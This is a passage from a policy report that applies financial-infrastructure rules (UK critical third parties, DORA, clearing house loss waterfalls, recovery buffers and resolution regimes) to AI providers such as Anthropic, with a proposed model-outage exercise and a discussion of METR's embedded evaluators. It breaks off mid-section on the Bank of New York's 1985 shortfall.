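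The FSB can't order anyone to run a test, and his main worry was attackers who use AI. But a bank that loses its AI provider to an attack faces much the same problem as one that loses it to a broken cooling system, so one exercise can prepare it for both.

### What Britain requires of a critical third party

Britain has turned many of these ideas into duties for the technology suppliers it designates. The FCA's *Critical Third Parties Instrument 2024* (2024) sets the following timetable.

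| Duty | Deadline |
| --- | --- |
| Interim self-assessment against the rules | Three months after designation |
| Map of the people, technology and suppliers behind each critical service | 12 months after designation, then regular updates |
| Incident playbook, and an exercise of it with a representative sample of client firms | 12 months after designation, with further exercises at least every two years |
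| Full self-assessment | Every year |
| Scenario tests | "Regular", with no fixed interval |

In a scenario test, the supplier must show that it could keep disruption to each critical service within a maximum tolerable level after a severe but plausible event. The supplier sets that maximum, but the rules require it to be appropriate. The playbook exercise simulates an incident to test how the supplier would respond and communicate, and the supplier must send the regulators a report on the exercise.

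When a real incident happens, the supplier reports in phases to the regulators and the affected firms. The first report describes the disruption, the expected recovery time and the cause, if known. The supplier sends further reports when the situation changes significantly. A final report gives the root causes, the planned repairs and how likely the incident is to recur. The rules set no deadline in hours for any of these reports and instead use wording such as "as soon as is practicable".

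These rules would fit an AI provider surprisingly well. If they had covered Anthropic in September 2026, its British bank customers should eventually have learned the root cause of Claude's outage, including whether it began in Memphis. The rules also count a loss of quality and a service "not performing as intended" as disruption, so a model that keeps answering but gets worse could trigger a report if the disruption is serious.

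Nobody knows yet how well the regime works. The first suppliers' designations took effect in July 2026, so their interim self-assessments were due that October and their first playbook exercises are due by July 2027.

The regulators can require a report on a supplier by a "skilled person", an independent expert, at the supplier's expense, so they don't have to rely on what suppliers report about themselves. If a supplier breaks the rules, they can publish a censure, restrict the services it sells to financial firms or ban it from selling them, but they can't fine it. The ban is hard to use against a supplier that many banks need, because cutting the banks off would cause the disruption that the regime exists to prevent. The threat of bad publicity is probably more useful day to day.

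### What the EU can compel under DORA

DORA gives each critical supplier a lead overseer, one of the EU's three financial supervisory authorities. The overseer can demand documents, investigate the supplier and inspect its premises. It then issues recommendations, and the supplier has 60 days to say it will follow them or explain why it won't.

The recommendations aren't binding. If the supplier refuses without a good reason, the overseer can say so publicly. National regulators can then press the banks that use the supplier and, as a last resort, make them suspend or end their contracts.

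DORA does allow fines, called periodic penalty payments, but only when a supplier withholds information, obstructs an inspection or fails to report what it has done about the recommendations. The fines can reach 1% of the supplier's average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months. A supplier with a turnover of €36.5 billion a year, or €100 million a day, could pay up to €1 million a day, or about €180 million over six months. That is probably enough to make a company hand over documents, but a company that provides everything required can ignore the recommendations without being fined.

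An official designing a regime for AI could combine Britain's binding rules and directions with the EU's daily fines. The fines should also apply to a provider that fails a test and doesn't fix the problem, since fines are much easier to use than a ban.

### Where these powers stop

Both regimes have trouble reaching a foreign parent company. British rules apply to a designated supplier wherever it does the work, and regulators can demand a skilled person's report from its parent. But the Treasury designates individual legal entities, as HSF Kramer's *HM Treasury makes first designations under UK CTP regime* explains, and the resilience duties fall on the designated entity. That entity must take "reasonable steps" to make connected companies in its supply chain cooperate. If an American parent controls the software and the chips, a British regulator may be able to ask about a fault but not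 order the parent to repair it.

Banks in the EU can keep using a critical supplier from outside the Union only if the supplier sets up a subsidiary there. EU inspectors can visit premises in another country only if the supplier consents and that country's authorities don't object. UK and EU regulators have agreed to share information about suppliers, which helps when both oversee the same company but gives neither power in California.

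The British powers also cover only services to the financial sector, as Katten's *HM Treasury designates four critical third parties to the UK financial system* notes. A financial regulator therefore couldn't use them to delay a model's retirement for a hospital that needs more time.

The supplier must tell client firms the results of its tests and the maximum disruption it considers tolerable. Each bank remains responsible for its own risk and has to compare that maximum with its needs. If the supplier tolerates four hours of disruption and the bank's fraud checks can stop for only one, the bank has to find a way to cover the other three.

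### A test for the sudden loss of a model

An authority could test what would happen if an AI provider discovered a dangerous flaw in its main model and withdrew it immediately, during working hours. It could invite the provider, the cloud companies that sell the model, the backup providers and a sample of critical users, including the software firms that connect those users to the model. The authority would write the scenario and send observers. Everyone would know the month of the test, but at each organisation only a safety officer and the few people needed to run it would know the day.

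The test could run like this:

1. Each user lists its critical tasks in advance, with the time each can stop before serious harm begins. The authority checks those limits and prepares test cases with known answers.
2. At 10:40 on a working day, the provider and the clouds start refusing the sampled users' requests to the main model. For the first ten minutes nobody explains why.
3. Users move to a backup model or do the work by hand. The authority sends the backup provider extra artificial requests, until its load matches what all of the main model's critical users would bring.
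4. After four hours the model returns and users switch back, which can go wrong too.

The call centre should run the test on recorded calls with a second team of staff, so that nobody waits longer for an ambulance. Lower-risk users can take part using their live work. A safety officer can stop the test at any time, but a user fails if the officer stops it because that user's fallback is unsafe.

Tests like this are less reckless than they may sound. Netflix's engineers have long used a program called Chaos Monkey to shut down the company's own servers at random during business hours, when staff are there to respond.

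The limits below are illustrative. The first two are for the call centre, and a bank's fraud team might have an hour to switch.

| Measure | How to calculate it | What counts as failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time to restore | From the first refused request until critical tasks have run normally for 15 minutes, minus those 15 minutes | More than 5 minutes |
| Critical tasks completed | Tasks finished on time in the first hour, by AI or by hand, as a share of those due | Less than 99% |
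| Error rate on the substitute | Wrong answers to 1,000 test cases, compared with the main model's | More than two percentage points higher |

The third limit allows for chance differences in scores. Two models that each get 2% of cases wrong on average will typically differ by about 0.6 percentage points when tested on separate sets of 1,000 cases. The authority should also count dangerous errors separately, because otherwise a misspelled street name would count as much as a missed heart attack.

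Suppose the call centre receives five calls a minute and takes 12 minutes to switch. Sixty calls arrive in that time, and staff sort 40 of them by hand but are late with the other 20. The centre therefore completes 280 of the first hour's 300 calls on time, or 93%. It fails on both switching time and completed tasks. Over an eight-hour test, the same 20 late calls would leave it at 99.2%, enough to pass on completed tasks. The authority therefore has to set the measurement period in advance.

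The observers might find that the backup model was ready within a minute but the software then waited 11 minutes for a manager's approval. In that case the call centre needs a rule that lets the software switch to the backup without approval, not another provider. It would not have found this out if it had left governance out of the exercise, as some of the infrastructures in the 2022 assessment did.

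If the backup provider runs out of capacity, the user may not be at fault. The authority can then ask the provider to reserve capacity for critical users, or tell some of those users to choose a different backup. After a first failure, participants should fix the fault and take a second test within a few months. The authority should fine only those who refuse to take part or leave the fault in place, because fining a first failure would give participants a strong reason to hide their mistakes from the observers.

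Most users could probably manage only one full test a year. After each significant change of model, the software could automatically send a small share of requests to the backup and compare the answers, which would catch many broken connections at little cost.

### Do embedded evaluators amount to supervision?

AI companies have begun to give outside evaluators access voluntarily. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic compared the researchers to the resident examiners whom regulators place inside the largest banks.

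METR's right to publish is the most impressive part of the arrangement. According to Сизов, Anthropic can't veto a report, although it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Bank examiners have much less freedom to publish because the law keeps most of their findings confidential.

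METR has used this right. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low. But METR also found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

On the same day, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for its conclusions. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from this assessment, a much broader right than the categories in the October announcement would allow. The work had started in August, so older terms may explain the difference. Readers could see METR's conclusions but couldn't check much of the reasoning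 behind them.

METR's independence is harder to judge. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic but received free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. Gyges's *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to step aside. METR's public disagreement with Anthropic is evidence that these ties haven't silenced it, but one disagreement can't show how METR would act if a finding threatened Anthropic's business.

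Who funds an evaluator matters less here than who controls its access. Fees from national banks fund most of the American agency that examines them, yet few people conclude that the examiners work for the banks. A bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners. Gyges's strongest criticism is that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

METR also has no legal power to make Anthropic answer a question or change anything. A bank examiner can demand any record, and the examiner's agency can order changes, fine the bank and remove its managers. Even those powers achieve little if nobody uses them in time. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed in March 2023, according to the Federal Reserve's own review.

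Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners is therefore fair about where METR's staff sit and how much they may see, but misleading about what they can do. There are also few of them. Bot Mutiny puts the November assessment at about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks. They were studying how quickly AI speeds up Anthropic's research, so a hospital can't use their findings to judge whether Claude would come back after an outage.

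The British rules on skilled persons could combine METR's expertise with the power it lacks. Under the FCA's version, the regulator can appoint the expert itself, the supplier has to help, and the expert reports to the regulator. If Anthropic were a designated supplier, the regulator could appoint METR's researchers to find out whether a backup site can carry Claude's traffic, and Anthropic couldn't end the work because it disliked the findings.

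## Prepare for a provider running out of money

An AI provider whose backup sites pass every test can still run out of money to pay for them. Financial regulation has separate rules for two kinds of clearing house losses. Default losses arise when a member can't pay, and non-default losses come from anything else, such as a cyberattack, a bad investment or a fall in revenue. Regulators know much more about how clearing houses handle default losses, but the rules for non-default losses suit AI providers far better.

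### Who pays when a member defaults

Suppose a member fails and the clearing house loses 500 when it disposes of the member's positions. It draws on four sources in a fixed order, which the industry calls the default waterfall. The last column shows what happens if the loss is 700 instead.

| Source, in order | Available | Pays at a loss of 500 | Pays at a loss of 700 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Failed member's margin | 300 | 300 | 300 |
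| Failed member's share of the default fund | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Clearing house's own capital | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Surviving members' share of the default fund | 200 | 125 | 200 |
| Still missing | – | 0 | 125 |

The failed member pays first, which gives every member a reason to limit its own risk. The clearing house then uses its own capital before the other members' money, so its owners lose money if it collected too little margin.

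At a loss of 700 all four sources are empty, and the clearing house has two main ways to find the missing 125. It can make a cash call, which obliges the surviving members to pay in more, usually up to a limit in the rules. Or it can cut gains. Suppose it owes 500 that day to members whose positions have risen in value. It pays them 375 and keeps 125, so each receives 75% of its gain. Cutting gains is quicker because nobody has to send any money. But it can hurt careful members. A bank that holds a derivative to offset a loss elsewhere still suffers the whole loss but receives only three-quarters of the gain.

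CPMI-IOSCO's *Recovery of financial market infrastructures* (2014) asks clearing houses to write rules in advance that allocate any default loss in full. Without such rules, a public authority or a bankruptcy court would have to decide who bears the loss. The guidance also tells clearing houses not to expect public money.

### The Nasdaq default of 2018

Einar Aas was a Norwegian electricity trader who paid more tax in 2016 than anyone else in Norway. He was a member of Nasdaq Clearing in Stockholm in his own name, with no bank to check or guarantee his trades. His positions lost money when the gap between Nordic and German power prices widened. According to FIA's *Deconstructing a Default* (2018), the gap had not moved by more than €1.60 in a day since 2011. On 10 September 2018 it moved by €5.56. Aas couldn't meet that day's margin call, and Nasdaq declared him in default the next morning.

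Nasdaq invited four members to bid for the positions. The winning bid left a loss of €114 million beyond the collateral Aas had provided. Nasdaq's capital covered the first €7 million, and a €166 million fund that the other members had paid into covered the remaining €107 million, according to BIS's *Two defaults at CCPs, 10 years apart*. Nasdaq did not use a further layer of its capital or a general default fund. Members then had to refill the depleted fund by a deadline or face default themselves, and they had refilled it by 17 September, according to Gulf Times' *Nasdaq restores Nordic clearing buffer after power*.

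The sequence kept the clearing house running, and taxpayers paid nothing directly. But 94% of the loss beyond Aas's collateral fell on members who had no part in his bets, some of them municipalities. Chris Perkins of Citigroup, a member of many clearing houses, complained at an industry conference that "That's not defaulter pays." Others proposed that clearing houses put up capital worth 10% of the default fund, which Matthias Graulich of Eurex Clearing said would cost his firm two years of profits.

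If Nasdaq had put up 10%, it would have paid €16.6 million and the members would still have paid about €97 million. More capital at that point in the sequence mainly gives the clearing house a stronger reason to be careful. Collecting more margin from Aas would have protected the members much more. Hester Serafini of ICE Clear U.S. told the conference that her firm's surcharge for very large positions would have covered the whole loss, though as an executive at a rival clearing house she has an interest in that conclusion.

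Sweden's financial regulator, Finansinspektionen, later fined Nasdaq Clearing SEK 300 million, about €30 million. Its *Warning and administrative fine* (2021) found that the firm checked its members' finances only once a year and relied on their latest annual reports, which could be out of date. It also found that Nasdaq had entered into new contracts at the auction that roughly offset Aas's positions, rather than really disposing of them, and had kept both sets until June 2019. The regulator also criticised an error in Nasdaq's margin calculations, but said it had not established that the error caused the 2018 losses (Finansinspektionen, 2021). A Stockholm court upheld the fine, PostTrade 360 reports.

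Nasdaq paid its members about €20 million in partial compensation. It put their final losses at between SEK 250 million and SEK 350 million.

### Why AI customers can't share the losses

Unlike clearing members, AI customers haven't signed rules that make them liable for one another's defaults. If one customer doesn't pay its bill, the provider loses the revenue and the other customers owe nothing.

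A legislature could make AI customers pay into a shared fund, but this would be hard to justify. A clearing house's default losses come from its members' trades, so it can charge each member according to the risk that member brings. An AI provider's losses come mostly from its own decisions, such as how many data centres to rent, which a customer such as a hospital can't see or influence. A clearing house can also cover losses by cutting the gains of members with winning positions, since every losing position has a winning one on the other side. An AI provider's losses don't create matching gains for its customers. Customers may have benefited from prices that were too low, but they can leave if the provider raises them.

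Losses at an AI provider would spread mainly to its suppliers and their lenders. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to spend about $121.3 billion on Google's cloud alone. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors) describes a company that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. That company has about $35 billion of debt, and the chip company Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of it. If Anthropic stopped paying the lease, Broadcom might have to pay the lenders. A supplier in trouble may also serve the backup provider, so an authority that wants to know who would suffer from a provider's collapse needs the suppliers' contracts as well as the customer list.

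The Swedish regulator's complaint about yearly checks applies even more strongly to AI. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. A supervisor would learn very little about the company's current finances from its 2025 annual accounts.

### The rules for losses from ordinary business

Clearing houses seem much better prepared for default losses than for non-default ones. In 2022 the FSB, CPMI and IOSCO published an analysis of clearing houses that are important in more than one jurisdiction, using scenarios extreme enough to exhaust normal resources. Mondo Visione's *CPMI And IOSCO Analysis Highlights Need To Continue Work* (2022) reports that all 15 clearing services tested absorbed their default losses, although about half needed recovery tools. In a cyber theft, most of the clearing houses would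 have needed resolution, in which a public authority acts to keep critical services running after the company's own plan has failed.

The likely reason is that margin and default funds usually cover only members' defaults, so the clearing house has to cover a theft from its own capital, which is much smaller. The results don't show how probable such a theft is, and the authorities asked readers to interpret them cautiously, partly because they couldn't combine the effects across the financial system. But the contrast is worrying for AI, because all of an AI provider's losses are non-default losses.

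Principle 15 of the PFMI and the recovery guidance set out how a private infrastructure should prepare for these losses. The main requirements are:

- Identify the services that are critical, and the events that could stop the company from providing them.
- Set triggers, such as a minimum level of cash, that start the recovery plan before it is too late.
- Keep a plan for raising new equity, which the board has approved.
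- Hold enough liquid net assets funded by equity to carry out the recovery or an orderly wind-down, and at least six months of current operating expenses.

"Liquid net assets funded by equity" are the cash, or assets the company can quickly turn into cash, left after subtracting its debts. A company with $100 million in the bank and a $60 million loan has $40 million in liquid net assets. A company whose only asset is a $100 million building has none, even if it has no debts. The company can't count money it holds against members' defaults, because it could need both at once in a bad year.

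In November 2025 CPMI-IOSCO published an assessment of how 34 infrastructures in 27 jurisdictions apply these rules. Thirteen years after the PFMI were published, a few still had no recovery plan. Some had no plan for an orderly wind-down, and a few of these said that closing would be difficult or impossible because they were monopolies or there were no alternative providers. Some had no explicit plan for raising equity.

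Existing plans often relied on untested assumptions. Most infrastructures had done little or no analysis of whether their recovery tools would work in time. Most of those with plans to raise equity expected to depend mainly on voluntary contributions from shareholders, and some expected to receive support because of their importance. Some held enough funds to cover six months of expenses without calculating what a recovery or wind-down would cost.

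The infrastructures volunteered for the assessment and described themselves, so it can't show how common these gaps are elsewhere. But these were closely supervised companies with stable businesses and a published standard to follow, and they still left out basic parts of that standard. An authority that only asks AI providers to have a plan should expect weaker plans than these.

### Six months of Anthropic's costs

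Anthropic had revenue of $16.96 billion and an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, so its operating expenses were about $17.5 billion. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports the same figure. At that rate, a buffer covering six months of operating expenses would be about $35 billion.

The PFMI don't specify how to calculate six months of expenses. The 2025 assessment found that many infrastructures use past accounts, while others use forecasts or budgets. The choice makes little difference to a clearing house with steady costs, but it matters a great deal for Anthropic, whose costs rose by about 65% in each of the last two quarters.

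| Period used for "six months" | Buffer |
| --- | --- |
| First half of 2026 | $17 billion |
| Second and third quarters of 2026 | $28 billion |
| Third quarter, doubled | $35 billion |
| Next two quarters, if costs keep rising by 65% a quarter | $77 billion |

The last figure is probably too high, because Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, and costs are unlikely to keep growing at their old pace for long. The first figure is clearly too low, since it wouldn't have covered even the third quarter. A regulator should use a forecast and update it every quarter.

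The expenses also include items that used no cash, such as $2.0 billion of charges for matching employees' donations. Excluding these charges and share-based pay, Anthropic's operating margin was 15%, which implies expenses of about $14.4 billion and a buffer of roughly $29 billion. Excluding the donation charges seems reasonable, but excluding share-based pay is risky, because a failing company's shares may be worth very little and it will need cash to persuade engineers to stay.

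Anthropic could probably meet the $35 billion requirement today. Nolan reports that it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and an available credit line at the end of September. The credit line wouldn't count towards the buffer, because borrowed money isn't equity. Mowshowitz estimates that the company has raised $141 billion and spent about $10 billion of it.

Some of that money came from convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. Until they convert, they are debts, so the cash they raised may not count as "funded by equity". Mowshowitz considers them effectively converted. These notes also account for most of Anthropic's net loss of $23.3 billion for the quarter. As the company's value rose, so did the value of the shares it would have to issue, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss even though the company pays out no cash.

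### Why $35 billion and $895 billion measure different things

Anthropic has also signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. That is about 26 times the buffer, but the buffer measures how long the company could pay its bills with no income, while the commitments are spread over about two decades and Anthropic plans to pay for most of them out of future revenue. Adding the two together would also count some costs twice, because computing power ordered for next quarter will become an operating expense next quarter.

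The timing of Anthropic's commitments matters more than their total. *앤트로픽, 3분기 순손실 2분기 대비 65% ↓⋯매출 46.7% ↑* (정, 2026) reports that $69.8 billion falls due within 12 months and $447.5 billion by the end of 2030. If the first year's payments are spread evenly, about $35 billion falls due in the first six months. Those payments alone could use up the entire buffer, leaving nothing to pay staff.

A simple stress test shows how much Anthropic depends on growth. If its revenue stays at the third-quarter level until the end of 2030, it will take in about $288 billion over those 17 quarters. Adding all of the $146.6 billion it can draw on now brings the total to $435 billion, which is not enough to cover the $447.5 billion due, even if it spends nothing on anything else. If revenue doubles and then stops growing, the company will take in about $577 billion over the same period and can easily meet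 the commitments.

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was about twelve times that of a year earlier, so it could plausibly double again. Anthropic could also cancel contracts with short notice periods, such as those with SpaceX, rent out computers it doesn't need or sell more shares. Other contracts are probably much harder to leave, such as the twenty-year lease Cape Fear Advisors describe on about 401 megawatts of data-centre capacity in Kentucky.

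A six-month buffer only gives the company and its customers time once the trouble is obvious. It doesn't address a mismatch that builds up over four years. An authority should therefore ask for both the calculation of the buffer and a schedule of commitments that shows when each payment is due and how much it would cost to cancel.

### Whether such a buffer makes sense for a fast-growing company

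The buffer costs less than its size suggests, because the company can keep it in government bonds. If investors expect to earn 12% on their money and the bonds pay 4%, the company has to make up the other 8%. On a $35 billion buffer, that is $2.8 billion a year, or about 4% of Anthropic's revenue at the third-quarter rate.

Growth is a bigger problem. By the doubling method, Anthropic's requirement would have risen from $21 billion after the second quarter to $35 billion after the third, so it would have had to set aside another $14 billion in a quarter when it made an operating loss. A company can do that easily while investors are enthusiastic, but when they hesitate, it has to cut its growth to meet the rule, possibly just when customers start to doubt it. Some regulators would welcome this because it forces a company to fund its expansion with equity rather than promises. But the rule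 would burden challengers most. A start-up that spends $2 billion a quarter on its first large model would need $4 billion in reserve before any hospital depended on it. The rule should therefore apply only to designated providers.

Six months of total expenses is also a poor measure of what an AI provider's users need. Most of a clearing house's staff and computers run its critical services, so its total expenses are a fair estimate of the cost of keeping those services going. An AI provider spends heavily on training future models, which users don't need while they switch to another provider.

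A hypothetical provider spends $1 billion a month: $500 million on computers for training, $400 million on computers that answer requests, and $100 million on the people who run the service. The six-month rule requires $6 billion. If the provider closes over six months, it stops training at once, and requests fall as customers leave, from 100% of normal in the first month to 80%, 60%, 40%, 20% and finally 5%. Answering those requests costs $1.22 billion and the staff cost $600 million, for a total of $1.82 billion, less than a third of what the rule requires. Customers who haven't left will keep paying, which further reduces the amount needed.

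This saving disappears if the provider's contracts make it pay for all its computers for the full six months, whether it uses them or not. The closure then costs $6 billion. Bankruptcy law may let a company abandon contracts, but a provider that relies on this no longer controls its own closure.

In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on computing power under short-term commitments, which cost much more than multi-year ones, and it blamed its operating loss mainly on this. It plans to replace short-term capacity with cheaper long-term capacity. That should improve its profits but make a wind-down more expensive, because the company would have more contracts it couldn't quickly leave. A supervisor who watches only profits would miss the higher wind-down cost.

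The best rule would probably require a provider to hold a buffer equal to the cost of its own wind-down plan, calculated from its actual contracts and checked by the authority. This is closer to the PFMI than the six-month rule alone, since six months is only a minimum under the PFMI. It would also reward a provider for negotiating good cancellation terms, because the provider could then hold a smaller buffer.

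### When to start the recovery plan

A provider in trouble should first try to recover by raising equity, cutting costs or increasing prices. But it has to start early enough that a failed attempt still leaves money for the wind-down. Suppose the invented provider needs four months to raise equity and loses $500 million in each of them. It should start when its liquid assets fall to:

$1.82 billion + (4 × $500 million) = $3.82 billion

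If the provider waits until it is down to $2 billion, it has only about 11 days before it must either begin the closure or spend money the closure needs.

Managers have a strong reason to delay a wind-down. Shareholders may lose everything in one, so they lose nothing more if the company gambles its remaining cash on another month. The Paris clearing house had a similar reason to gamble in 1974. So the provider should have to tell the authority when it reaches the trigger. It should also keep the wind-down money in a separate account and need the authority's consent to spend it on anything else. Some infrastructures in the 2025 assessment also use an earlier warning level. At least one has a system of lights, in which orange alerts the managers and red starts the recovery plan.

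The plan for raising equity also has to work in a bad market. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a plan to sell shares on the Nasdaq exchange, which would give the company another way to raise money later. A special share would keep 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder decisions with the founders, however many ordinary shares Anthropic issues. The founders therefore have less reason than most to delay a share sale for fear of losing control, but buyers may still be scarce after a collapse in the share price.

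Existing investors could promise money in advance, for instance by signing a contract to buy shares if the provider's cash falls below the trigger. An AI provider's investors are often also its suppliers. Amazon has invested $8.0 billion in Anthropic through convertible notes and also rents it computers. Such a supplier has good reason to rescue its customer, but a general fall in demand for AI would hurt the supplier at the same time. A provider therefore shouldn't count on one investor to rescue it. The recovery guidance also warns against relying on a single source of new capital.

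### An orderly wind-down of a model service

If recovery fails, the provider needs a plan for closing that gives its users time to move. CPMI-IOSCO found that some infrastructures have arranged to transfer their members' or clients' assets to a similar infrastructure. Customers who move to another model have to test it first, whereas a security stays the same when it is transferred.

A workable plan might have these steps:

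1. Stop training, and stop accepting new customers.
2. Announce a closing date that gives even the slowest critical users enough time to move.
3. Close little-used models first, and keep the versions that critical users depend on running at two separate sites.
4. Let customers download their saved conversations, their records of past answers and the data they used to adapt a model.
5. Pay the engineers who run the service a cash bonus for staying until the end.
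6. Refund prepaid credits, and sell the weights, transfer them to a trustworthy owner or destroy them. Until then, protect them from theft as carefully as before.

The announcement itself could make the plan fail. Customers may all leave in the first week, suppliers may demand payment in advance, and engineers may take other jobs despite the bonus. Revenue would then fall much faster than in the example, and the remaining providers might not have enough spare capacity for everyone who wants to switch. The authority could agree with the other providers on the order in which customers switch, so that hospitals and emergency services get capacity first. The failing provider could offer lower prices to customers with less urgent needs who agree to leave later.

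A provider that runs out of money could have thousands of large customers to move. More than 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic over a year, and about 250 of those spent over $10 million, according to Rijo. The provider could assign an engineer to each of the 250. But spending is a bad guide to who needs help most, so the provider also needs a list of critical users and how long each one takes to move.

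The plan also needs frequent updates. Anthropic's net revenue retention is about 900%, which means that existing customers now spend roughly nine times what they spent a year earlier. A wind-down plan from last autumn would badly understate the workload they need to move.

Even a good plan takes longer to carry out than the crisis that triggers it. Nasdaq held its auction within two days of Aas's default but didn't finish getting rid of the positions until the following June. If an AI provider runs out of money while customers are still moving to another provider, only a new owner or a public authority can keep the model running for them.

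## Keep the service running when the company cannot

Financial authorities can take over a failing infrastructure when its own recovery plan hasn't worked, and sometimes earlier. In Britain, the Bank of England can put a clearing house into resolution. A court can put a payment or settlement system into special administration, in which an administrator runs the company and must put keeping the service running ahead of creditors' interests. There is no public record of anyone using either power on a real failure, so almost all the evidence for them comes from laws and plans.

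### Taking over a clearing house

The FSB's *Financial Resources and Tools for Central Counterparty Resolution* (2024) defines the aim of resolution as protecting financial stability and keeping critical services going without exposing taxpayers to loss. It recommends giving the resolution authority a choice of tools, because no single tool works in every failure.

HM Treasury's *Central Counterparties Special Resolution Regime Code of Practice* (2024) explains when the Bank of England may act. Four conditions must hold:

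1. The clearing house is failing or likely to fail.
2. Nothing else is reasonably likely to save it, or the steps that might save it could themselves harm the UK financial system.
3. The public interest makes it necessary to use the power.
4. An ordinary winding-up would not meet the regime's objectives as well.

The second condition lets the Bank step in before the clearing house has used all its recovery tools. For example, if the recovery plan relied on cash calls that would bankrupt several members, the Bank could act before those members failed.

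The Bank then has eight options, which it can combine. Some of them would suit an AI provider much better than others.

| Power | What it does at a clearing house | Would it help with an AI provider? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take control | Gives the Bank the directors' powers or the shareholders' votes for a set period | Yes, almost unchanged |
| Write down claims | Cuts what the company owes to unsecured creditors, after its shareholders have taken losses | Partly, because it removes debts but brings in no cash |
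| Transfer to a buyer or a bridge company | Moves the business to a new owner, or to a temporary company until the Bank finds one | Yes, if the computing contracts can move too |
| Cash call | Makes members pay in up to three times their default fund contributions after a non-default loss | No, because an AI provider has no members |

The Bank can also remove directors and senior managers under its supervisory powers. A safeguard called "no creditor worse off" limits the losses the Bank can impose on anyone. The Treasury can set up a scheme to compensate people who lose more in resolution than they would have lost in an insolvency. An independent valuer has to estimate the difference. This would be hard to estimate if the company were an AI provider, because a leading model may be worth little within months.

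According to the Bank of England's *Central counterparty resolution execution and resolvability outcomes* (2026), the Bank would run a clearing house in resolution by giving orders to its existing staff, who would carry them out on its existing computers. The Bank would not use systems of its own, because they would cost too much and could introduce new faults. The clearing house therefore has to show that its staff, suppliers and access to cash would last through a resolution. The Bank also warns that a sudden change of owner could cut a clearing house off from technology it shares with its parent group.

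The present British regime took effect at the end of 2023, but important details are undecided. In the 2026 paper the Bank was still asking how to divide a cash call fairly among members after a cyberattack, and it expects to publish its policy on resolvability in 2027. The World Federation of Exchanges' *CCP Risk and Regulation in a Challenging World* reports much less progress on resolution than on resilience, and says policy work slowed as memories of the financial crisis faded. In reply to the Bank's paper, ISDA and FIA asked for more openness about resolution plans, so that clearing users wouldn't have to assume the worst in a crisis.

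Similar powers have worked for banks. In March 2023 the Bank of England sold the British arm of Silicon Valley Bank to HSBC for £1 over a weekend, and customers could use their accounts on Monday. But HSBC was a much larger bank and was willing to buy. An AI provider might fail because investors had lost confidence in the whole industry, and then its rivals might be unable to buy it.

### An administrator with a duty to users

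An ordinary administrator tries to get as much money as possible for creditors. Under the Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013, the administrator of a payment or settlement system must first keep the system working, and protects creditors only as far as that duty allows. Only the Bank of England can ask the court to appoint this kind of administrator. The job ends when the administrator has rescued the company or transferred its business to another company.

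The Act's rules on suppliers are the most useful part for AI. Once the administration begins, a supplier of software, data processing, secure networks or staff can't cancel because of the insolvency or demand payment of old debts as a condition of continuing. It can stop only if new bills go unpaid for more than 28 days, if the administrator agrees, or if a court accepts that continuing would cause the supplier hardship.

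The Treasury can also bring a payment system's key technology supplier under the regime. In principle, that could include an AI provider if a payment system came to depend on its model. But the Act covers only companies registered in the UK, so it wouldn't reach an American parent that held the weights and the computing contracts.

Payment systems are a poor guide to funding a foundation model service after its company fails. In *Payment and Settlement Systems Special Administration Regime* (2013), the UK Government expected running costs to be "relatively minor". The administrator would first use money that would otherwise go to creditors, then borrow from member banks, and turn to the Treasury only as a last resort. The government set up a separate regime for clearing houses because their potential losses are so much larger.

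Britain has special administration regimes for other industries too. A survey described in Oxford Law Blogs (2026) found that their triggers and funding differ widely, that many contain outdated provisions, and that some have never been used. The energy regime has been used once, and that case is a better guide to AI than any payment system because the failed company had to keep buying expensive energy.

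Bulb, an energy supplier with 1.5 million customers, collapsed in November 2021 when wholesale gas prices rose. A UK parliamentary committee noted that its rescue was the first use of the energy regime. Customers kept their gas and electricity, but the government did not announce a buyer, Octopus Energy, until October 2022. By the end of January 2023 taxpayers had put in £3.02 billion, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into Bulb Energy* (2023). The government expected to recover nearly all of it from Octopus and the rest from energy bills. BBC News' *Octopus to repay £3bn to taxpayers for Bulb rescue* later reported that repayment was under way and that lower energy prices had cut the expected final cost. Keeping the service running required a government willing to risk £3 billion for more than a year.

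### The night the Bank of New York ran short of $22.6 billion

Central banks can also keep an infrastructure running by lending to it, sometimes within hours. In 1985 the Bank of New York was one of four institutions that cleared most trades in US government bonds for Wall Street's main brokers. It received bonds from sellers and passed them to buyers. The Federal Reserve's transfer system debited the bank's account when bonds arrived and credited it when they left.

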